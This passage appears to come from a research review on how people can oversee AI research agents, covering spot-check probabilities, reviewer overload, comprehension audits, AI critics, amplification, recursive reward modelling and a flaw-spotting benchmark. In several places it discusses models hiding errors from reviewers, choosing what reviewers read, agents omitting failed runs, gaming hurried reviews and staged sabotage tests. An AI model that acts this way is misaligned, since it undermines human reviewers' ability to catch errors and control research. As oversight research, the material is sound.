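With more errors the chance improves. Let *f* be the fraction of the context that the reviewer reads and *d* the number of errors. Each error has a chance of 1 − *f* of being in the unread part. If the errors are scattered independently, the chance that all of them are there is

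(1 − *f*)^*d*

| Share of the context read | Chance of missing a single error | Chance of missing all of 3 errors | Chance of missing all of 10 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 25% | 75% | 42% | 6% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 0.1% |

A reviewer who reads a tenth of careless work with ten errors has a 65% chance of finding at least one, which would be a reason to look further. If a better model makes only one of those errors, the chance of finding it falls to 10%. Partial reading is therefore less likely to reveal a problem in research that is nearly right than in research with many errors.

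The formula also overestimates the reviewer's chance of catching an error, because it assumes they recognise every error they read. Someone who reads a tenth of the context and recognises only half of the errors in it has a 95% chance of missing any given error. The error in the deception study is even harder to catch because the reviewer has to see two separate lines. If they read many short passages chosen at random, the chance that both lines are among them is about 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Some errors don't appear in the context at all, such as an obvious comparison that the agent never ran.

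Text search can work better than reading when the reviewer knows what to look for. Searching the logs for "exclude" or "failed" takes seconds and doesn't depend on any model's judgement. It would probably have turned up the nine crashes, though perhaps along with hundreds of harmless failures. But it won't find kinds of mistakes the reviewer hasn't thought of.

Random spot checks are much more useful for estimating how often errors occur than for catching any particular error. Suppose an agent's output contains a thousand claims, and a reviewer thoroughly checks 30 chosen at random and finds no errors. If 10% of the claims were wrong, this would happen only about 4% of the time, so the true rate is probably below 10%. To show with similar confidence that the rate is below 1%, the reviewer would have to check about 300 claims. A developer could reasonably use such checks to decide whether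 an agent's routine work is good enough, but they give little protection when one wrong claim in a thousand is enough to make a safety assessment wrong.

### When the model chooses what the reviewer reads

Most reviewers read the passages that look important, and they increasingly use AI tools to identify them. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 79% of developers used AI to understand a proposed code change or to guide their review of it. Fewer used it to decide where to direct their attention, with 25% using it to decide which changes to concentrate on and 13% to choose between whole sets of changes.

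The calculation above no longer works when the model chooses the tenth that the reviewer reads, because the choice may be related to where the errors are. Three illustrative cases, each with one error and five hours of reading, have very different results:

- A model that knows its weak points and reports them might put 80% of its errors in the selected tenth. The reviewer's chance of finding the error rises from 10% to 80%.
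- A model that is hiding the error will leave it out of the selection, and the chance falls to zero. Adding more errors doesn't help the reviewer, as long as they all fit into the other nine-tenths.
- An honest model that hasn't noticed the error will choose passages that it considers important. It considered the crashes unimportant, so the chance could be below 10%.

A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in the selected passages can't tell which of these cases applies. The help may be very valuable, but how valuable depends on facts about the model that the reviewer can't learn from the passages.

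Reviewers can measure this over time if they keep part of their reading random. A reviewer might spend four hours on the passages the model selected and one hour on passages drawn at random from the rest. That hour covers only about 2% of the context, so it will rarely change the result of any one review. But after 50 reviews, the random hours will have covered about as much text as one full context. If reviewers have found several serious errors in that text that the model never flagged, they know its selections are unreliable. They have to draw the random passages after the model has finished, so that its output can't depend on which ones are drawn.

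As a related improvement, Bowkis and colleagues suggest requiring agents to point out the important decisions they made. In the deception study, a rule that every excluded experiment counts as an important decision would have alerted the reviewer to the crashes. Because people choose that rule, it depends less on the agent's judgment of what matters, but they have to think of it beforehand.

### Ways to avoid reading the context

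The most complete solution is an argument that doesn't depend on what the model has read, like the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. An agent doing experiments can't provide such an argument, but it can deliver its data, code and instructions in a form that lets the reviewer recalculate the main result.

Such evidence can take a lot of effort to check and still be worth having if it settles the matter. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) divides the effort of checking a claim by how decisive the evidence is, on a scale from 0 to 1. A proof that takes 100 hours to read and is almost fully decisive counts as about 100 hours. A simulation that takes ten hours to check, but resembles the real world so loosely that its decisiveness is only 0.05, counts as 200.

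An agent has to do extra work to make an argument self-contained, and for many questions it can't. A package of data and code can reproduce the fall from 12% to 4% exactly and still omit the nine crashed runs. A description of the experiments, written before any of them ran, would let a reviewer see that 60 were planned and 51 were reported. The proposal from the start of this account, for six months of work on detecting deception, can't be made self-contained because its value depends on how two hundred papers fit together.

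Independent repetition uses extra computing power to save human time. A second agent gets the question but none of the first agent's notes, and a person compares the two answers. If the answers agree, the person may be willing to accept the result without reading either agent's context.

The agreement is weaker evidence if the agents tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the question has a yes-or-no answer and each agent is wrong 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong 4% of the time and both are right 64% of the time, so when they agree they are wrong in about 6% of cases. Now suppose each agent is still wrong 20% of the time, but half of its mistakes are on questions that mislead both agents, and the rest are independent. When they agree, they are then wrong in about 14% of cases. If the agents are copies of one model, they may share more than half of their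 mistakes.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) provides some evidence of such overlap. In the study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature journals. Criticisms overlapped by 21.0% between pairs of AI reviewers and by 3.1% between pairs of human reviewers. These figures cover only what the reviewers noticed, and the overlap in what they missed could be different. Still, a second AI reviewer seems to add less than a second human would. About a quarter of the AI criticisms had no close human counterpart, so adding one AI reviewer to a human panel looks more useful than replacing the panel with several AI reviewers.

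Repetition should work better when the second attempt uses a different developer's model or a different method. Repeating the work takes at least twice as much computing power, though that may cost less than 50 hours of an expert's time. If the answers differ, somebody has to find out why, which may mean reading the contexts after all.

### Condensing a body of research

When agents have produced hundreds of papers, a person who asks an agent to pick out the most important ones has to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues propose *compactification* instead. An agent would periodically write a few completely new research outputs, designed to convey as much as possible of what the whole collection had established. People would then study these closely.

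In the proposal, a separate agent sees only the new outputs and tries to predict the conclusions of the original papers. The more accurate its predictions, the more information the condensed version has preserved. Developers could use this accuracy as a score in training, so that models learn to write better condensed versions. Fewer outputs also make it easier to see which ones depend on the same assumption.

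A new experiment has an advantage over an ordinary summary because people can examine it and run it again, instead of having to trust a report about other papers. For example, if a hundred studies suggest that a certain pattern in a model's internal activity predicts deception, one well-designed new study could test that directly.

But the score measures agreement with the original papers, and those may be wrong. If a hundred papers share a mistaken theory, a condensed version that repeats the theory will predict their conclusions very well. The score could also give too little weight to rare exceptions. Suppose 995 of 1,000 papers report that a model behaved safely and five report that it didn't. If the condensed version led the second agent to predict "safe" every time, the agent would be right in 99.5% of cases, but the other five papers may matter most for a safety assessment. A developer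 could give such exceptions more weight, if somebody knew in advance which ones deserved it.

The second agent may also get more from the outputs than a person would, because it may have similar training to the agent that wrote them and could fill gaps or interpret shorthand that human readers can't. A test with human readers would address this, but it would take up the human time that the method was meant to save. Bowkis and colleagues list compactification as an idea for future research and report no trial of it.

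### When review becomes a formality

Each of these methods reduces the amount that people have to read. Whether the reduction is enough depends on how fast the amount of work grows. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the limit as

V × L ≤ C

If properly reviewing all the items that need it in a given period consistently takes more time than reviewers have, they must skip some items or rush all of them. Naito argues that review then becomes nominal, meaning people still sign off on the work but no longer examine it properly.

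Institutions can struggle to see the damage. Suppose reviewers examine 100 items a month, five of which contain an error, and they catch four of the five. The number of items then triples, with the same error rate, but the reviewers can still examine only 100. They will still catch about four errors a month, so their records will look the same as before, while the number they miss rises from one to about eleven.

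Naito assumes that the work grows by a percentage each year and capacity by a fixed amount. The work must eventually exceed capacity, because compound growth always overtakes linear growth. Suppose reviewers start with twice the time they need and the work grows by 30% a year. Without new reviewers, they run out of time after 2.6 years. Adding a tenth of the original capacity every year extends this only to about 3.9 years, while halving the growth rate to 15% extends it to about five, even without hiring. Tools that make reviewers faster by a fixed factor also only delay the shortfall. At 30% growth, a permanent 95% cut in the work per item, which is more than most review tools promise, adds 11.4 years.

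Naito therefore proposes limiting how much work enters review, based on features a computer can count, such as the number of claims and pages in a patent application. Naito assumes the model's growth rates and restricts the argument to fields where anyone can submit work and no machine can check it. An AI company, by contrast, decides how many agents to run, so it is responsible if they produce more than its staff can review.

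Some evidence suggests that less time per item makes real reviewers more lenient. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who have fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then search less for earlier inventions and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

You et al. define *verification pressure* as the number of claims multiplied by the effective time needed to check each one, divided by the total time available. With 100 claims a month, five hours for each and 100 hours in total, the pressure is 5, and reviewers can check one claim in five. For the rest, according to You et al., they rely on signs of quality that are quick to assess, such as a benchmark score or an appearance of technical depth.

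In their model, the correlation between a paper's score and its true value is

ρ = 1 / √(1 + (1 − *q*)²*r*)

where *q* is the share of claims that reviewers check and *r* compares the variation in reviewers' errors, when they rely on such signs, with the variation in the papers' true value. If reviewers check everything, *q* is 1 and the correlation is perfect. With *q* at 0.2 and *r* at 1, it is 0.78. If *r* rises to 4, because the papers have become more alike in quality or better at looking good, it falls to 0.53. The formula assumes that every paper gets the same mixture of checking and guessing. If reviewers instead checked a fifth of the papers fully and guessed about the others, the first figure would be slightly lower, at about 0.75.

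The model also covers authors, who divide their effort between being right and looking right. Looking right helps them only when nobody checks. Once that benefit exceeds what the first bit of honest effort would bring, their best strategy is to make no honest effort. You et al. stress that this can happen while a journal's decisions still look reliable. The authors in their model are people with careers, but an AI whose training rewards depended on hurried reviews would face a similar choice.

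AI can add reviewing capacity as well as use it up. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026), a mathematical model of journals, finds that AI assistance shortens review only if the capacity it frees plus the bad papers it screens out exceed the extra work from new submissions. If AI tools free enough time to review 30 more papers a month and screen out another 20, but easier writing brings in 60 more, authors will wait longer than before. Better screening also helps by deterring some submissions.

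Software companies have already faced a version of this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) is a study of a company that had told its developers to double their output. AI eventually wrote about 90% of its pull requests, or proposed changes to the code. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company kept up by sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, while people reviewed no faster than before. The share of changes it accepted stayed about the same, and the number it later reversed grew more slowly than the total. This is mildly reassuring, but developers reverse only the changes in which they find faults.

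Open-source AI projects show a similar pattern among the heaviest users of agents. Bodkin and colleagues examined projects from 224 organisations and measured the share of pull requests that someone other than the author had formally reviewed. The rate stayed at about 80% for changes without signs of AI use and was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with them. This difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for who had contributed the changes. Among developers who run fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use. A formal review is a rough measure, since a person can approve a change without reading it or read it without leaving a record.

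By mid-August 2026, agents at OpenAI were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices. To keep up with all of the agents' output while doing their own jobs, people there would have had to read several times faster than the agents worked. These figures don't show how much of that output anyone needed to read.

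Reviewing capacity may even shrink. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people learn to check work by doing it themselves first, often as juniors on routine tasks. If agents take over those tasks, fewer people gain the experience, checking becomes more expensive, and people can verify a smaller share of the work that companies use. The experts who remain also speed up the automation, because checking agents' output produces examples that the next agents can learn from. The argument is theoretical, and people might learn to check in other ways, such as by studying AI mistakes. If the argument is right, reviewers who lack only the context today may also lack the expertise after some years of approving summaries.

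## Testing whether the responsible people still understand the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose a *comprehension audit* to test whether people still understand the AI research they approve. Independent experts would question the people responsible for a piece of research, who would have to answer without AI help. If nobody could explain an important part of the work, the company would have to stop building on it until somebody could.

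Several experiments suggest that people who delegate work to AI often understand it less well than people who do it themselves, which is a reason for such audits.

### What people learn from code that AI writes for them

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to build two features with a Python library that was new to them. One group worked by hand. The other had an AI assistant that could see their code and would write a correct solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, the group that worked by hand averaged 67% and the AI group 50%. The AI group finished coding about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The score gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, a skill that reviewers of AI-written code need. The engineers without AI ran into more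 errors while coding, and the researchers suspect that fixing those errors helped them learn.

How people used the assistant may matter as much as whether they had one. Four engineers who let it write everything averaged 39%. Two others who let it write the code but then asked it questions about the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the engineers chose their own way of working, so the more curious ones might have scored well anyway. The participants were also learning something new, whereas a senior researcher may supervise agents in a field they already know well.

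*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested how well people understand code they have just produced. The 35 participants, a mix of students, academics and professional developers, wrote one short Java program by hand and another with a chatbot. The experimenters then planted errors in both programs and, without warning, asked the participants to find them. On average, participants found 11% more errors in the code they had written by hand and worked 20% faster on it. Understanding fell significantly among those who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task. Each program was a single method within a small project, so the experiment can't show how large the gap would be for a codebase of thousands of lines.

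Other results are mixed. Oertel and colleagues cite a study of 21 people that found no major difference in understanding with and without AI. They also cite a study of 54 students building websites, where those who used a coding agent did much worse on questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot. The second study is closer to current research practice, where agents do most of the coding. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

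Some teams give code they don't understand back to the AI. One developer in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) said that "people cannot understand the code, so we let AI inspect it". The AI fixes the bug and the team reruns its tests. The software keeps working, but the team understands it no better and relies more on the AI and the tests.

A company can't measure this loss by how much its staff use AI. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) points out that people who delegate a great deal can maintain their understanding by testing, explaining and modifying the results, and that even one critical component that nobody understands can put a team at serious risk.

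### How much understanding is enough

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a minimum, which they call the *cognitive integrity threshold*. It is the least that a person in a particular role must understand to be able to do three things:

- check an output for more than whether it sounds plausible
- reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure
- recognise when a task has gone beyond its safe limits and needs to stop or go to someone else

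Being good at one of these doesn't make up for being unable to do another. A software developer wouldn't have to remember syntax, but would have to know what assumptions the program relies on, which conditions must always hold and how the program can fail. Lin and colleagues use the term "empty oversight" for cases below the threshold, where a person can still approve or reject the work but has no sound basis for choosing.

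Lin and colleagues expect oversight to fail suddenly. While the AI works well, its help hides the gaps in people's understanding. When something unusual happens, people have to work out which assumption failed, and all the gaps matter at once. More reliable AI could make this worse, because people get less practice when fewer things go wrong. The argument resembles older concerns about automation in other industries. Lin and colleagues don't measure the threshold or show that oversight collapses at one point instead of declining gradually.

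More practically, they suggest testing people with the AI switched off. Developers might diagnose a planted bug or trace a past incident to its cause. Lin and colleagues warn that in a company that rewards speed, people can learn to give the shortest answer that meets the requirement. If someone can't reach the threshold, they say, the company should redesign the work, narrow the person's role or give the responsibility to someone else, because otherwise the human in the loop is mainly there to take the blame.

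### Who faces an audit and what they must know

Bodkin and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure with consequences. Auditors would examine a *contribution*, meaning a unit of research that changes a company's products or beliefs, such as a finished experiment with its conclusions or a change to how the company trains its models. One contribution might include hundreds of agent runs. The people who directed the work and accepted its results are responsible for all of it, however much the AI did.

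The auditors need specialist expertise in the field and long-term access to the company's code, documents and plans. They prepare without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice. It lasts perhaps 90 minutes and resembles the oral defence of a thesis. Contributors may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse anything or produce answers. They have to say if an answer depends on something they learned after finishing the work, because the audit tests what they understood when they approved it.

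The required depth depends on the topic:

| Required understanding | Topics |
|---|---|
| Deep | Architecture and design; how the code behaves; the research process and the reasons for the main decisions |
| Familiarity | Key findings; analysis of the results |
| Limited | The internal workings of AI models; the root causes of their behaviour |

The limited tier exists because nobody fully understands how large neural networks produce their behaviour. It requires contributors to know only what is generally known in the industry. They don't each have to know everything, as long as at least one of them can answer adequately on each important aspect.

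The auditors then give one of three grades. A *pass* means the group showed acceptable understanding of everything the auditors examined, though minor gaps may remain. A *conditional pass* is for a failure in a less important area, or for knowledge the group lost when someone left, and it sets a deadline for fixing the problem. A *failure* means the auditors found at least one critical gap, or a pattern of weak answers about something central.

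After a failure, the contributors pause development, and the company pauses the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including releases for internal use. The pause lasts, even during an appeal, until the auditors verify that the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, or failures in critical systems, the unit also loses its authority to release anything, and the company has to withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards. Individuals face no disciplinary action, partly so that they have less reason to bluff.

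### Understanding the work and getting it right

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two fictional cases, which they drafted with an AI model. In the first, a team has built a system that tries many training configurations and automatically passes the best model on to other teams. Agents wrote about 70% of the code, and every change passed its tests and was reviewed. The team's leader explains the design well and says the ranking excludes any run that stops early. When an auditor asks to see the code that does this, a contributor finds that it instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore beat finished ones. Nobody in the room knows whether this has happened, and the team fails.

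In the second case, an engineer reran a benchmark after an odd result, got a normal one and reported it. The engineer can list three possible causes and explain why the team didn't investigate further, but admits having no justification for discarding the first run. The team passes, with advice to be more rigorous. Bodkin and colleagues treat this as an error of scientific judgement by someone who understood the work, and they don't want to give people a reason to hide such errors.

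In the earlier example of a deception study, the agent left nine crashed runs out of its report. An auditor could quickly find out whether any human knew about them by asking how many of the 60 runs the results covered. But if the researchers knew and had also assumed the crashes were a technical problem, they could pass the audit with a wrong conclusion. A reader who relies on the audit result is still trusting the researchers' judgement, but has better reason to think they know what they approved.

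The standard is also lower for results than for code. That suits software engineering better than safety research, where the hardest errors to find are often in the conclusions people draw from experiments. A safety team might reasonably ask for deep understanding of both the results and the code.

### How many audits a company needs

Auditors can examine only a sample of the work. Suppose a fraction *p* of all contributions would fail an audit, and the auditors pick *n* of them at random. Each one passes with probability 1 − *p*, so they all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

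1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 audits all come back clean with probability 0.75^17, or about 0.8%, which leaves a 99% chance of finding a failure. Solving for *n* and rounding up gives the figures that Bodkin and colleagues report:

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
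| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |

If the failure rate were 1%, it would take 459 audits to have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At a rate of 25%, it would take 17 audits, or 35 if the auditors recognised only half of the failures.

These numbers are for detecting a widespread problem. A company with 1,000 contributions a quarter, of which 250 would fail, could expect 17 random audits to catch about four. The other 246 or so would go ahead unless the failures prompted a wider search. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose some contributions at random, to track trends, and others because they look risky. They also hope the prospect of an audit will change behaviour, citing a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation.

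### What happened to code review

One warning sign could be that people review code less closely. In their study of open-source AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues counted formal reviews and also measured how much reviewers commented. They compared the first quarter of 2024 with the nine months to June 2026 across 2,135 code repositories. Each quarter had between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted pull requests.

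Among 337 people who contributed regularly throughout, the median amount of code submitted rose 183%, from about 6,300 lines a quarter to 17,700. These figures exclude accounts that submit changes in bulk. The researchers found traces of AI use in 17% of all pull requests by the end, but many tools leave no trace, so the true share is higher.

Reviewers' comments didn't increase as fast as the amount of code they reviewed. In early 2024, people left 3.96 comments on specific lines per thousand lines reviewed. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 1.44 for changes with signs of AI use (36% of the early 2024 rate) and 1.82 for other changes (46%).

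Much of this fall comes from pull requests getting longer. The average reviewed pull request grew from about 370 lines in early 2024 to 600 in June 2026, or 770 where there were signs of AI use. Multiplying the comment rates by the amount of code reviewed shows that comments per reviewed pull request fell by about a quarter, from about 1.5 to 1.1, with or without signs of AI use.

That could mean they were reading less carefully, but there are other explanations. AI-written code may contain fewer of the small slips that attract comments, or an AI reviewer may have pointed them out first. A reviewer can also understand a change completely and have nothing to say about it. The line counts include automatically generated files, which people have little reason to read. And the comments come from reviewers, whereas an audit tests the people who produced the work, who may have learned a lot while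 directing the agents.

Bodkin and colleagues accept that comment rates can't prove whether people still understand the work, but would use them to decide where to look. In their fictional case of the faulty ranking, auditors picked the team because its output had tripled while its comments per line had fallen. Inside a company, auditors could also use records of staff conversations with agents to see how precisely staff specify tasks, how often they question the results and how long they spend looking at them.

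Developers' reports are consistent with the comment rates. In the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers said that when they work with AI, they review fewer pull requests and more often lose track of what their code is supposed to do. They reported almost no change in how much they find and fix bugs.

### Measuring oversight across a company

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it, so understanding is only part of what a company needs to control its research. The paper's *oversight gap* is the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more work and leaving fewer people with hands-on knowledge. It can also narrow the gap, because AI could take over routine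 tasks and give people more time to check the work, and because agents leave more detailed records than human researchers do.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of automation and its effects. The most direct measure of whether checking works is a retrospective on defects. A company would take a random sample of AI-generated code and analyses, record who or what had reviewed each item, and track the errors found later. If reviewed items had as many errors as unreviewed ones, the reviews might be achieving little, or they might be working well on items that people had chosen because they were the riskiest. A fair comparison would therefore need similar items in both groups. The count would also leave out errors that nobody finds.

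In another test, a company would instruct an AI to sabotage research in a copy of its working environment and record how often the company's oversight systems noticed. The test would measure whether those systems can catch deliberate sabotage, but not how often a model would attempt it unprompted. Measures that take less effort include tracking how much time researchers spend reviewing AI output, asking how much AI contributed to major decisions, and listing what agents may do without human approval. Chan and colleagues recommend interpreting the measures together. For example, a rise in both AI's role in major decisions and the number of defects is more worrying than a rise in either alone.

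None of these measures has a set level at which a company should stop. Bodkin and colleagues see the main advantage of audits as the fact that a failed audit triggers a specific action. But auditors still have to judge what counts as a critical gap, so the threshold is only as consistent as their grading.

### Objections to the audits

Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at an AI company, and Bodkin and colleagues call their grading rules immature. They propose a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits, in which the auditors would have no power to stop any work. It would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time (45 per audit) and 150 hours of staff time. Two auditors would grade each case separately, and the pilot would count as a success on grading consistency if they agreed at least 90% of the time. The pilot couldn't show that the audits detect ignorance, because a run of clean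 results could mean either that the staff understand their work or that the questions are too easy.

Contributors might also cram for the audit. The short notice and follow-up questions make this harder, and auditors can compare the answers with notes and decision records from when the work was done. Cramming would still help the team understand the sampled contribution better, but the auditors would then overestimate how well the company understands the work they didn't sample.

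Competition is a more serious difficulty. A company racing its rivals has a reason to weaken the audits, and auditors who depend on it for income or access have a reason to be lenient. Bodkin and colleagues answer that outside rules could bind every company and prevent companies from choosing their own auditors. They note that Anthropic and OpenAI have already agreed to give independent evaluators access similar to employees', although neither agreement covers testing what staff understand. They also argue that companies have their own interest in keeping track of their research.

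That interest competes with the benefits of automation. In July 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, described a stage of AI adoption in which hundreds or thousands of agents run and people step in only for exceptions, and said Anthropic was moving towards it. A team that had to understand every contribution deeply couldn't work that way. The proposal would therefore limit how fast a company can automate its research, which would be a much bigger burden than the time spent in the 90-minute meetings.

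Such a limit would be hard to justify if AI systems could review the work reliably alone. Lin and colleagues reply that good average performance doesn't remove the need for people who can step in when something rare and serious goes wrong. Their reply holds only if people would handle such cases better than another AI would, which may stop being true. Bodkin and colleagues would require human oversight until someone makes a strong case that AI can do without it. Making that case would still take people who understand the research well enough to tell when an AI reviewer has missed something.

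## AI critics, decomposition and recursive evaluation

Someone who can't check a whole piece of research may still be able to check one objection to it, or one part of it. Three methods build on this idea. In *critique*, an AI points out possible flaws and a person checks them. In *iterated amplification*, a person splits a hard question into parts and AI assistants answer each part. In *recursive reward modelling*, assistants trained on easier evaluations help people with harder ones.

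### A critic that people can check

An AI critic receives a question, an answer and the material the answer relies on. It writes several criticisms, each naming a specific flaw. A person checks each criticism against the material and discards the mistaken ones. The person can then use the confirmed flaws to reject the answer, correct it or give it a low score in training, but can't tell whether the list of flaws is complete.

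Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), using short summaries of stories and articles. In one example, a summary said that a story took place in a medieval kingdom, and the criticism was that it should have mentioned that the setting was a video game. A reader can confirm this from the words "Minecraft Steve" in the story.

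Some readers looked for flaws alone, while others also saw eight criticisms written by a model. The readers with help found about 50% more flaws. They might have accepted bad criticisms, so the researchers also used summaries in which the writer had deliberately hidden a flaw. Readers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. The summary writers judged 73% of the criticisms from readers working alone to be valid, and 71% of those from readers with help, so the help didn't make readers noticeably less careful.

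Even with help, readers missed the hidden flaw more often than they found it, though the passages were no longer than about 3,000 words. The model's criticisms were also less useful than human ones. More encouragingly, although larger models wrote summaries whose flaws were harder to find, their ability to criticise those summaries improved faster.

Saunders and colleagues also compared how well a model could detect that an answer had a flaw with how well it could describe the flaw. They found no clear sign that the gap between the two abilities was closing in larger models. A model may therefore have information about a problem that it doesn't put into words. A warning that doesn't identify the flaw is much less useful to a reviewer, because it gives them nothing specific to confirm.

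### Splitting a question into parts

Training normally requires somebody to demonstrate good work or to judge it, and for some tasks nobody can do either. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed building the training signal out of answers to easier questions. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a simple version. It writes Amp(M) for a person who answers questions with access to a model M. The procedure runs as follows:

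1. The person takes a hard question, splits it into smaller ones and puts those to copies of M.
2. The person combines the replies into an answer to the original question. This is the answer of Amp(M).
3. The developer trains M to produce that answer directly, without the person.
4. The person starts again with the improved M, which can now handle harder parts.

If the person always asks five smaller questions, the first round uses five replies from the original model. In the second round, each reply stands for five earlier ones, so the answer draws on the equivalent of 25. By the fourth round it draws on the equivalent of 625, though the person still reads only five. The person is trusting that each round of training accurately reproduced the previous round's work. A mistake the model learns in the first round can end up in every later answer that depends on it.

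Christiano and colleagues reported that the method learned complex behaviour efficiently in algorithmic environments, which are artificial problems with exact answers. Research questions rarely have exact answers, and it may not be obvious how to split them into smaller ones.

### Assistants that help people give a score

In ordinary *reward modelling*, people rate what an AI system does, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the system to earn high predicted ratings. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed this as a general approach to alignment. The approach works only if people can rate the results, so *New safety research agenda*, an announcement of the work, suggested training assistants to help them.

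*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, describes the recursive process. The first agent, A₀, learns from human ratings alone. It then helps people rate the work of A₁, which learns a harder task. A₁ helps people rate A₂'s work, and so on. In a related plan, each generation of released models oversees the next.

In slides for a talk, Leike (2019) split the evaluation of a piece of research into smaller tasks, such as checking whether it is well written, whether it is new, and whether its experiments and proofs are correct. An assistant handles each task. In the example, three answers are "yes", one question doesn't apply, and the person approves the work. This makes the person's part very easy, but the approval is only as reliable as the assistants' answers.

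Amplification trains a model to imitate the answer that a person and their assistants would give. Recursive reward modelling trains the model to get a good score from them, so it can find solutions they would never have thought of, but also ways to exploit mistakes in their scoring. As announced in 2018, the scheme depends on evaluation being easier than doing the task, an assumption Wentworth later questioned.

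### One proposal taken apart

Splitting a judgement into parts can help a reviewer decide whether to fund the proposal for six months of work on detecting deception. Suppose the researchers want to build a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether the model is lying. They would train it on small models that people had taught to lie, then use it on a much larger one. The reviewer could divide the funding decision as follows.

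| Smaller question | What an assistant could supply | What the reviewer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Have earlier probes worked on models other than the ones used to train them? | A result and a quotation from each of the two hundred papers | Check the quotations, or a random sample of them |
| Has anyone already done this? | The closest earlier studies | Read those studies, but not confirm that the search was complete |
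| Do the honest and dishonest test answers differ in anything except honesty? | A specific difference, such as length | Measure it |
| Is six months long enough? | The time that similar projects took | Compare them with the plan |
| Do small models that people taught to lie resemble a large model that learned to deceive on its own? | Arguments on both sides | Form an opinion that other experts may not share |
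| How much would a working probe improve safety? | Arguments on both sides | Form an opinion that other experts may not share |

Reading two hundred papers at two hours each would take 400 hours, while checking one quotation from each at three minutes apiece would take 10 hours. However, a quotation can be accurate and still omit a qualification that appears ten pages later.

If the dishonest test answers are longer than the honest ones, a probe meant to detect dishonesty may learn to detect length instead. A reviewer could easily overlook this, but once an AI critic has raised it, they can confirm it in minutes.

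With amplification, the reviewer would combine the six answers into a verdict, and the developer would use that verdict to train a model to give such verdicts on its own. With recursive reward modelling, the developer might first train an assistant to find differences between sets of test answers, a skill people can check. That assistant would help people score whole proposals, and the developer would use the scores to train a system that writes proposals.

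Either way, the verdict depends heavily on the last two questions, which the assistants did the least to answer. A reviewer who thinks small models reveal almost nothing about large ones should reject the proposal regardless of the other answers.

### Spotting one planted flaw

These methods need AI assistants that can recognise a bad experiment. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested this ability using experiments from papers highlighted by three leading machine learning conferences. An automated process rewrote each experiment as a proposal, typically about 1,050 words long, then made a second version with one planted flaw, which usually changed about 2% of the text. The most common flaw was to change a second factor along with the one under study, making it impossible to tell which caused the result. The researchers removed pairs that were easy for some models,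 leaving 1,858 pairs.

A model has to pick the sounder of two designs. It sees each pair in both orders and gets credit only if it is right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Claude Fable 5 scored 79.6% on the pairs it answered, but it declined to answer 7.8% of all pairs. Some models' answers depended a good deal on the order. Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of single comparisons but in both orders for only 43% of pairs.

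Models often noticed the relevant issue and then misjudged it. One altered design left failed cases out of a win rate. A model called this exclusion a red flag when the original design came first, but praised it when the original came second. The agent in the earlier deception study made a similar choice when it dropped nine crashed runs. In other cases, models preferred the flawed design because it gave more detail or followed common practice.

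People with graduate training in machine learning checked 210 pairs, and Ebadian and colleagues estimate from these checks that 86% of the benchmark's flaws are real and consequential. Some of the models' apparent mistakes are therefore probably faults in the benchmark. The checkers knew that each pair contained an altered design, so their answers don't show how well people would do at the same task unaided.

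In one respect the test was too easy, because a real proposal doesn't come with a sound version for comparison. When models rated each design separately on a scale from 0 to 100, Opus 5 was still the best, but it rated the original higher in only 68.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Every model did 4 to 19 percentage points worse than when it saw the two designs side by side.

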